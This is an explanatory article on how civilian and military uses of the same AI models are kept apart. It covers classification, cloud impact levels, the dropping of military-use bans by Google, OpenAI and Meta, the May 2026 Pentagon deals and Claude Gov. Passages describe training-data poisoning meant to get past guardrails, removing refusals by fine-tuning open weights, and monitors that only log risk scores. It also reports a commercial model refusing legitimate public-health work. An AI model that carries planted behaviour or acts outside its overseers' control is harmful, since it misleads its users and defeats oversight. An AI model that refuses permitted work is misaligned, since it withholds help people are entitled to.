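# Separating civilian and military use of the same AI systems

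## What has to be kept apart, and where the line can be drawn

The largest AI companies sell versions of the same models to the public, to civilian agencies and to armed forces. In 2025 a school secretary could ask Claude, a model built by the American company Anthropic, to draft a newsletter for parents, while an intelligence analyst on a classified US network could ask a model from the same family to summarise field reports. The secretary should never see anything from those reports, and the analyst has little use for a tool that avoids military subjects because its makers tuned it for the general public.

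Most of the large American AI firms now have to manage both civilian and military customers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection.

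### One set of weights, many copies

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing patterns it learned from a very large body of existing text. To train one, a provider (the company that builds or hosts the model) runs that text through the program and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the text better. Once training stops, the weights determine how the model responds. The provider then usually fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers and of requests to turn down. Refusals, where a model declines a request, come largely from this stage. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international expert assessment, a growing share of AI progress in general also comes from this stage.

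A model's weights are a file, and with enough chips the same file can run in a commercial data centre and in a locked room on a military base, with no connection between the two copies. A copy does not learn from its users unless somebody collects their conversations and trains on them. The best public account of this comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and cannot read what users type into it. To change anything, the company has to train a new model and provide it as a replacement. Some providers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open weights"), which lets an army run the model without dealing with the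 provider.

"The same model" can mean different things. A military user may have the general model sold to the public and businesses, with identical weights on different machines. Or the user may have a government variant that the provider has trained, configured or licensed separately.

### What counts as secret, and which machines may hold it

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of US classification according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To see classified information, a person needs clearance at its level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" that particular information. Information on some subjects is held in compartments, which are open only to people cleared for that subject. The order also lets a few senior officials create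 special access programs for still smaller groups.

Controlled unclassified information ranks below the classified levels, but a law or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect it. A soldier's medical record is an example. Much everyday military paperwork is in this category, so the first mass-market military chatbots could be useful without handling any classified files.

Cloud services need approval before they can hold federal data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of commercial cloud services for the whole government, so that each agency doesn't have to start from nothing. The program is changing fast. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two routes to certification (an older one called Rev5 and a newer one called 20x), quarterly reports, and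 a deadline as short as 15 minutes for reporting some security incidents.

The Defense Department adds its own grades, called Impact Levels, which are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. The table follows the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing.

| Impact Level | Data | Who may share the service | Usual way in |
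|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data, and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone, including businesses and the public | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Mainly US government bodies and their contractors; sometimes other customers | The military's unclassified network, or approved private or internet links |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Federal bodies, and contractors running systems for them | As for level 4 |
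| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal bodies, and contractors running Secret systems | SIPRNet, the military's Secret network |

The guide is not entirely consistent about level 5. A general passage allows logical separation, in which software keeps customers apart on shared hardware, for unclassified services. A later passage, marked as under review, requires physical separation from every customer outside the federal government. DISA has since revised the guide; Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* lists a sixth release, from December 2025.

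This guide does not cover Top Secret. The May 2026 announcement mentions "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Such systems may be air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet, so someone has to carry new software across and install it.

An authorisation covers a particular service, and often only a particular configuration of it. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* covers data up to level 5, but only for customers who use its Assured Workloads controls and a higher tier of support. The level concerns data protection and is not evidence that a model's answers are accurate or that anyone should use it to pick targets.

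### Five places to draw the line

Civilian and military use of the same AI system can be separated by hardware and network, by model version, by the data used to train the model or given to it as input, by contract, and by who has access. In practice, arrangements combine several of these because each one leaves gaps.

Separate machines are the most tangible barrier. At Impact Level 6, the servers, the storage and the systems that manage them form a closed enclave in a building approved for classified work, so somebody who breaks into the public chatbot has no direct route from there to Secret documents. At lower levels, where customers share hardware, DISA worries about flaws in the software that separates customers, and that police with a warrant for a company's data might seize disks that also hold the military's. Physical separation does not change the model itself. DISA expects the level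 6 infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering, and a model that makes false statements to the public will make them on a Secret network too. Isolation also prevents the provider from seeing misuse, because a connection that could carry evidence of it out could also carry secrets.

A separate model version can address differences in the behaviour users need. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or negligence in the episode. Public health laboratories need to ask about pathogens, so limits suited to the general public do not suit them. A government variant such as Anthropic's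 Claude Gov can have different limits without loosening those on the public product. But if it starts from the same base as the general model, it also inherits what that base learned, including anything an enemy planted there, which is harder to remove. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) describe "poisoning", in which an attacker places text on web pages that a provider is likely to collect, to make the finished model misbehave in chosen ways. They argue that an adversary could get round any fine-tuning or guardrails a military adds later.

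Keeping data separate depends mostly on whether a model is trained on documents or only retrieves them. If a provider trains a model on a document, traces of it enter the weights, and the model may later reproduce parts of it, which researchers call memorisation. Retrieval avoids this because the system looks up relevant documents when a user asks a question, gives them to the model, and can discard them after the session. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most …*, illustrates the difference with an analyst who works on Iraq. Under retrieval, her assistant can search only a library that matches her clearance, so a question about spies in China finds nothing. If the agency had trained one model on all its files, the same question might get an answer, because the weights don't keep information from different files separate.

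Controlling which documents an assistant can retrieve won't always keep secrets off an unclassified network, though. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the individual items do not. An assistant that connects information across many unclassified documents could therefore produce a secret on a network that isn't authorized to hold one.

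Contracts can restrict a model by purpose, which none of the technical barriers can do. A usage policy, the terms on what customers may not do with a model, can allow intelligence analysis and forbid autonomous killing with the same weights on the same server. But such a policy is hard to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit." The company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. Outsiders know even less. According to Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), written by a critic of the department, the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in its agreements with the eight companies. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense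 Department, set out to remove such limits by ordering its officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under such a clause the provider sets no limits beyond the law, and the military's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge what the law allows.

Security clearances decide which of a provider's engineers may work on a classified system. The company needs a clearance too, and Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared for Top Secret work. DISA also requires that military customers be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the department controls, which makes it harder for the provider's staff to read that data. These measures keep uncleared people out, but they do little about a cleared person who misuses the system. They also don't cover the people who worked on the model at the start of the supply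 chain. Khlaaf and colleagues note that many people shape a commercial model before the military uses it, including workers who label data and score answers, and that nobody can fully trace who they were. Any of them could have degraded the model, deliberately or through carelessness.

### Spillover in both directions

When these barriers fail, military information is the most obvious thing that can enter civilian products. German warns that prompts typed into a commercial service may end up in later training or in temporary storage that the provider can see. DISA forbids providers to use the department's data for anything outside the contract, so with authorised services this should happen only through error or breach. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the same rules let providers own many of their logs on billing, capacity and malicious activity. These logs contain no documents, but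 a sudden surge in use at one command could be informative. Changes to a model's behaviour could also carry over, though this is more speculative. A company that has learned to make a model refuse less for a military customer owns the method and perhaps the training examples, and could reuse either in a general model.

Civilian material also moves into government and military use, and there are more examples of this. In the CDC case, limits meant for the public reached a government laboratory. Khlaaf and colleagues are more concerned about personal data. Commercial models learn from text and images about ordinary people, taken from the web or bought from data brokers, and the facts that help target an advertisement can also help find a person. Someone who posted family photographs in 2015 did not agree to their use in surveillance. Khlaaf and colleagues offer weaker evidence that general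 models are already used this way. The Israeli targeting systems they discuss at most length were not general models, as they acknowledge, and several of their other examples are proposals and sales pitches from 2024.

A dispute over military use can also disrupt ordinary business. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could also do business with Anthropic. A firm that sold boots to the army and used Claude for its invoices would have had to give up one or the other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that the ban was unlawful.

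### Why not build separate models?

A military that trained its own models from scratch would avoid much of this. Most don't, for reasons of money, speed and staffing, and the Department of War memorandum of January 2026 addresses all three. It proposes to "leverage the hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI, a sum no defence ministry could easily match for one kind of software. It authorises special hiring and pay to attract engineers whom the companies also want. It also makes a vendor's ability to deliver its latest model within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) compares this with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its air-gapped cloud for Top Secret work, long enough for a model to fall well behind newer ones.

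Buying from the market also gives the Pentagon a choice of suppliers. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told CNBC that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible", in a clear reference to Anthropic. Providers benefit because they can sell the military a model they have already built. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years.

The argument for separation rests mainly on traceability, the ability to document every part of a system back to its origin. Militaries normally require this of equipment that lives depend on, but no one can do it for a model trained on much of the public web. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may have to insulate military AI from commercial models, and ask them to study whether models built without commercial sources would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. They caution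 that a purely military model would still make mistakes, and that an adversary able to observe its outputs could still extract some of what it had learned.

How much sense this makes depends on the task. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) observes that military drones use different models from those of the leading AI companies, whereas in science, engineering and military research the civilian and military versions are likely to look much alike. It proposes limiting weapons platforms, because limits on increasingly general models would be harder to establish. That seems right but incomplete. A system that recognises vehicles from the air has a narrow task and can be trained on its own data, with a known history. But a system that summarises reports needs a broad command of language, which comes from training on a vast range of text, so a defence ministry that built one from vetted text alone would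 probably get a worse summariser.

The 30-day rule makes even the milder forms of separation harder. Every new Claude model for the Pentagon went through security tests and independent evaluations by cloud companies and the department before anyone could use it in operations, and a government variant also needs its own training. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A month may be enough to copy a general model onto a classified network and check that it runs, but it leaves little time to find out how the model behaves on military work.

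## Google, OpenAI and Meta: how bans on military use were withdrawn

A provider that turns away all military customers does not need to separate civilian from military use. Several of the largest AI companies came close to doing this until recently. Google ruled out weapons in 2018, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, and Meta forbade military use of Llama, its family of open-weight models. By May 2026, Google and OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks under clauses that allow any lawful use, and Meta had opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

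### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied AI to help analyse the footage. Hays (2024), in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies*, reports that the company insisted this served only "non offensive purposes". But Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting workflows. The two descriptions are compatible, because labelling a lorry in a video hurts no one, but an officer may then use the label to decide what to strike.

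In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* puts the petition at roughly 4,000 signatures and the contract at a few million dollars, so Google had little money at stake. Google let the contract run out, and Palantir, an American company that builds data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, took over the work. US forces were still using Maven in the 2026 war with Iran.

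In June 2018 Google also published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list covered weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same principles, Google promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

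A missile's guidance system clearly fails the "principal purpose" test. The drone-video software is harder to classify, and a general model such as Gemini, which Google sells to everyone, has no principal purpose. Google had partly foreseen this problem, and said that one factor it would weigh was whether it was providing a general tool or building something to order. Even if the 2018 text had stayed in force, Google could have argued that selling Gemini to the Pentagon complied with it, though critics could still have cited the text against the company.

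When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. In 2018 DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis both signed a public pledge, run by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), the new text commits Google to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

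Google gave its reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which Hassabis co-wrote and which did not mention that the list was gone. Google argued that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks for companies to follow. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments building AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

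Privacy and human-rights groups criticised the change at once. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called what remained "an almost meaningless reference to human rights". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its commitments with language vague enough to allow weapons and surveillance work.

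The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. Before the change, an outsider could check a project against a list. Now Google decides for itself whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and outsiders rarely see its answer, let alone its reasoning. Google has a fair point that a technology with thousands of uses fits badly into a list of forbidden products. That was a reason to rewrite the list around uses, such as choosing targets without human approval, but the company dropped the list instead.

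Google has kept the 2025 version of its principles and said in its February 2026 responsibility report that they still guide its work. Hassabis has gone further and claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, turntrout contrasts this claim with Hassabis's part in the post that announced the change.

### Gemini on classified networks

Alex Turner ("Turntrout") was a research scientist at DeepMind who spent two months trying to stop Google from signing a classified contract. The longer version of his *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a partisan account by someone who lost the argument, but it describes in detail how a provider decides on such contracts.

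Turner first organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to block any deal that crossed "basic red lines". About 250 employees signed it. In March 2026 Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its court fight with the Pentagon over the limits it had kept on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The *New York Times*, in a passage Turner quotes, reported that the brief added to some officials' doubts about Google. They remembered the 2018 protest over Maven and worried that the company might sign a deal and then back out again.

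Turner also drafted 25 pages of rules that Google could have put to the Pentagon. They would have barred any system using Google's AI from selecting and attacking targets without human control over each engagement, and barred anyone from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would have checked compliance on targeting. Where the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked to read the legal memoranda that declared a use lawful. This was a serious attempt to deal with a provider's inability to see into a classified network, though Turner expected that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all". When Turner messaged Hassabis about the draft, Hassabis said to send it to two senior policy staff, who by Turner's account did nothing with it until Google had signed.

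On 27 April 2026 Google employees sent Pichai an open letter against classified military work, signed by more than 580 people, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter: "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power." The signatories argued that Google could be sure of avoiding such harms only by refusing all classified work.

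Google confirmed the deal the next day. The Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web points out that this wording is advisory and that the contract does not define "appropriate".

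The word "lawful" allows some uses that a newcomer might expect it to exclude. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy data about Americans from brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Senator Warren observed in her July 2026 letter to the defence secretary that no US law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

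Google also gave up some control over the model itself. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the company agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, interpreted the terms as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge, called the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. But Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller portion of its contract, and that other clauses might undo the assurances in the published part.

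Google did turn down one military project in February 2026, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, though it had been advancing in the competition. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google seems to have kept part of its 2018 distinction after deleting the text, since it will sell a general model for any lawful purpose but still hesitates to build custom controls for a weapon. This keeps its engineers off weapons projects but does much less to prevent Gemini from being used for weapons, because on an air-gapped network Google cannot see the questions, the answers or what anyone does with them.

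Google defends the deal by saying that it is one supplier among many. It told reporters that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It also had a practical reason to sign. Anthropic had refused similar terms two months earlier, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The same label could have hurt Google's large government business.

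### Why the second protest failed

The 2026 staff campaign had gathered around a thousand signatures by early May, fewer than the 2018 campaign, and faced much more determined opposition from management. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, gave *Fortune* two explanations. Years of layoffs had made technology workers easier to replace, and after Maven Google had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher told *Fortune* that many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never announced it to them. Rivals had also already signed, so a Google refusal in 2026 would probably have had little effect on the Pentagon.

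DeepMind employees in London then asked Google to recognise two unions, which would cover about 1,000 people, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Google declined voluntary recognition later that month but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

A Google director also left in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October, Sofia Liguori resigned. She was a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to the company's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google appeared to have no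 power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes its acceptable use policy and its AI principles, according to 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report.

Dean announced his exit in August. The Pentagon deal was not necessarily the reason, since DeepMind insiders who spoke to Fortune (2026) about that summer's departures complained about both delayed models and the internal fight over defence contracts.

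### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024

OpenAI had changed its policy earlier and more quietly. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy disallowed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm. OpenAI had therefore dropped its general ban on military work but kept its ban on weapons. The news site The Intercept noticed the change two days later.

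OpenAI told the site that it had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It added that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, replied that the company had replaced a clear prohibition with wording that stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. Both sides had a point, because the old rule, read literally, would have stopped an army hospital from summarising its own paperwork, but the new one leaves OpenAI to decide whether summarising intelligence reports counts as harm when a commander uses the summary to plan a strike.

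Anthropic kept its general usage policy but announced exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Anthropic still banned them from using Claude for designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. It reasoned that limits written for the general public do not always suit an agency with its own legal mandate and oversight.

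This approach is more precise than OpenAI's edit because it loosens one rule for one kind of customer and leaves the rules for everyone else unchanged. But it also makes the published policy less informative, because readers cannot tell from the general rules which agencies have an exception or exactly what it permits. They have to trust the company to grant exceptions sparingly.

None of the companies gave money as its main reason, but Hays treats it as one of the most important. By late 2024 the industry had spent hundreds of billions of dollars developing and running these models and had to show some return. Hays counted close to $1 billion in official Pentagon contracts to AI companies over the previous two years. That is small compared with the spending, so the companies must have been attracted mostly by the prospect of future revenue. An investor told Hays that defence contracts bring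 in large sums each year and can last for a long time. A former Pentagon official said that some contractors try at first to stay out of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack, but that this reluctance sometimes fades as the sums grow: "Once you get in, you want to expand."

### Llama, ChatBIT and what a licence can do

Meta's case differs from Google's and OpenAI's because Meta had published Llama's weights. The licence let almost anyone download and adapt the models if they followed an acceptable use policy that banned military, warfare and espionage uses.

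In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had ignored that condition. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for answering questions on military subjects. They hoped it would also help with intelligence and operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Reuters found no proof that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

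Meta called the use unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It also played down the importance of a single, outdated model to a country investing so heavily in its own AI, and one of Meta's research leaders doubted that such a small training dataset could achieve much. That may well be right about ChatBIT, but the next case may involve a better model, and the researchers may not publish a paper about it.

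Customers usually use a commercial model by sending requests to servers that the provider runs or supervises. The provider knows which account is making the requests, can log them, and can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. A user of open weights copies the model onto their own machines, and their requests never reach the provider. Meta learned of ChatBIT from what its makers had written publicly. The provider also cannot recall the model, and existing copies would keep working even if Meta took down its download page. Refusals offer little protection either, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

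The licence still deters people who have something to lose by breaking it. An American defence contractor has lawyers, auditors and assets that a US court can reach, so it is unlikely to build a product on software it has no right to use. A Chinese military institute has much less to fear. Before November 2024, therefore, Meta's ban on military use probably kept Llama out of American defence companies but not out of the Chinese army.

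Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It argued that American open models should become the world standard ahead of Chinese ones, to the benefit of US and allied security. It later extended the permission to several allied governments. The ChatBIT episode gives this argument some force, since a ban that only one side obeys is hard to defend on security grounds. But the exception lifted the ban only for the users most likely to obey it. Meta still had no way to enforce the ban on users beyond its reach, or to see what either group did with Llama.

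Google went further with Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models. In April 2026, about three weeks before the classified deal, it released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict the purpose of use. An army that downloads Gemma 4 therefore does not breach the licence by using it for military work.

A closed model on an air-gapped network resembles an open one in some ways, because the provider cannot monitor it or switch it off. But the provider still has a contract with a known customer and decides whether to supply the next version.

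### The eight agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon now buys both closed and open models. Its announcement on the morning of 1 May 2026 listed seven companies, and Oracle was added a few hours later. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it had deliberately signed up makers of closed models, infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and suppliers of open-source models, which he called "a new effort here". The open suppliers include the chipmaker NVIDIA, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection, a start-up founded to build open models. The appeal of open weights is easy to see after the quarrel with Anthropic, because once the military has a copy, no supplier can withdraw it or insist on new limits.

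All eight agreements allow "lawful operational use", in the words of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Oracle (2026) used the phrase "lawful use" in its own statement. The department did not say when the models would reach classified networks or what, if anything, it was paying. A spokesperson admitted that some of the companies were still finalising details.

Warren's letter lists other information that was missing in July. She asked for the full text of each agreement, whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She asked what safeguards the contracts contained on surveillance and autonomous weapons, how the department checks the accuracy of targeting information that AI produces, and how it compares models from different companies. She also asked why it had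 chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly. That question concerns safety as well as favouritism, because outside researchers cannot test a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

If Amazon or Oracle hosts a model that another firm built, both the host's terms and the builder's could apply, and the Pentagon has not explained which would govern a dispute.

### The rules on record

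The table gives the most recent rule on record for each of the four companies, with its date. A published policy covers ordinary customers, but a government contract can override it.

| Company | Published rule | Position on US classified military use |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No list of banned applications; "appropriate human oversight" and a weighing of benefits against risks (principles of February 2025, reaffirmed February 2026) | Any lawful government purpose, with advisory wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons (April 2026) |
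| OpenAI | No developing or using weapons; national-security uses need the company's approval (October 2025) | Lawful use; OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety mechanisms (April 2026) |
| Anthropic | General limits, with exceptions for selected government agencies (June 2024) | Not among the eight; refuses mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons (May 2026) |
| Meta | Llama licence bars military use, with an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors (November 2024), later widened to allies | Not among the eight (May 2026); its open weights can run on any network |

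## Claude Gov: a separate model on classified networks

The exceptions that Anthropic announced in June 2024 changed the terms on which selected agencies could use Claude, but not how the model behaved. A model tuned for the general public tends to refuse some requests that are routine in intelligence work, so Anthropic built a government variant, Claude Gov, which the Defense Department has used since March 2025.

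Most of what the public knows about Claude Gov's design comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, especially the order that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August 2026. She relied on sworn statements by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, for the technical facts. The government had the chance to contradict them but mostly did not try. The statements therefore carry more weight than a press release, though less than an outside inspection would.

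### From Anthropic to the analyst's screen

Claude Gov grew out of work on a commercial model. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a blog commentary that summarises Ramasamy's statement, Anthropic first had employees with security clearances fine-tune Claude Sonnet, one of its general models, for classified settings. It later developed Claude Gov on its own initiative and at its own expense. This kind of fine-tuning need not involve real secrets, since invented reports with the right markings and vocabulary would probably provide much of the training needed.

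Anthropic then hands the finished model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. German traces the hosting arrangement on the classified networks to a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which operated the cloud services and secure software platforms that host Claude. The model's weights are stored on servers in Amazon's cloud. The analyst works in Palantir's software, which sends her question to the model and returns the answer, so she may never deal with Anthropic.

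Before approving a new version, the cloud provider and the department give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. The customer then confirms that the new version works as expected and retires the old one.

Ramasamy compared the deployed model to a cake in a restaurant, which neither the diner nor the chef can alter once the waiter has served it. The comparison fits the model's weights, but whoever runs a platform can usually write standing instructions that the model receives before each question, and can filter its answers. The department and its contractors may therefore be able to change how Claude Gov behaves without a new model, while Anthropic cannot.

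Before all this, Anthropic had received separate approvals for the company and for Claude. The company's Top Secret clearance, obtained after its long vetting, lets it support classified projects. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, authorised Claude for FedRAMP High, the program's top tier, and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which do not cover classified data. Only the tests determine whether a given version of the model is fit for military work.

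### How it differs from the model the public uses

Lin described three layers of protection on the general model and noted that only some of them exist on Claude Gov.

| Layer | General model | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to follow Anthropic's principles and refuse certain tasks | Tuned to refuse less with classified documents, military operations and threat analysis |
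| Live monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts; cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's terms for ordinary customers | Fewer restrictions, but no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |

Training is the hardest layer to compare from outside. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's ruling in a parallel case, draws on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude. The company has blocked some specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on a written "constitution" of general principles, including weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. These principles affect answers to questions no one anticipated, so it is difficult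 to list everything the model will decline.

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Gov do not make clear how much of this training it shares. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" but "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. Both can be true, because two models can undergo the same tests and get different results. A result that would delay a public release, such as the model answering a question about how to get past an enemy's radar, may be what a government customer wants. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which results Anthropic accepted for Claude Gov but would have rejected for the public product.

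The monitoring layer changed more. On the general model, Anthropic's safeguards check for harmful activity during the conversation and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only keeps a record, so a prompt with an alarming score gets the same answer as one with a low score. Lin's order leaves open who, if anyone, reads the scores. An inspector inside the department could still find them useful, but only if the department decides to look at them.

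Anthropic has also loosened the usage policy. Its 2024 exceptions allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence but kept a ban on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the policy for defence work also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The two bans in the table remained throughout. The department's platform partners had agreed to this policy, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the terms as part of Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor. For classified work, Anthropic's limits therefore seem to have reached the military through its contract with another company.

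### What a breach would look like

Suppose an analyst gives Claude Gov a large set of phone-location records and asks it to profile thousands of Americans. The model might refuse, if Anthropic's privacy training still has an effect after the tuning and applies to the request. If it doesn't refuse, the monitor records a risk score and the analyst gets her profiles. She has broken the usage policy, but Anthropic cannot read her prompt, see the score or shut the model down. The company would learn of the violation only if someone told it. It could then complain to the contractor, go to court or decline to supply the next version, but the copy on the classified network would keep working in the meantime.

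On the general model, Anthropic's safeguards might have flagged the same request at once, and the company could have suspended the account. The two bans on Claude Gov are only contractual, but they still offer some protection because government lawyers read contracts and officials may not want to break one knowingly.

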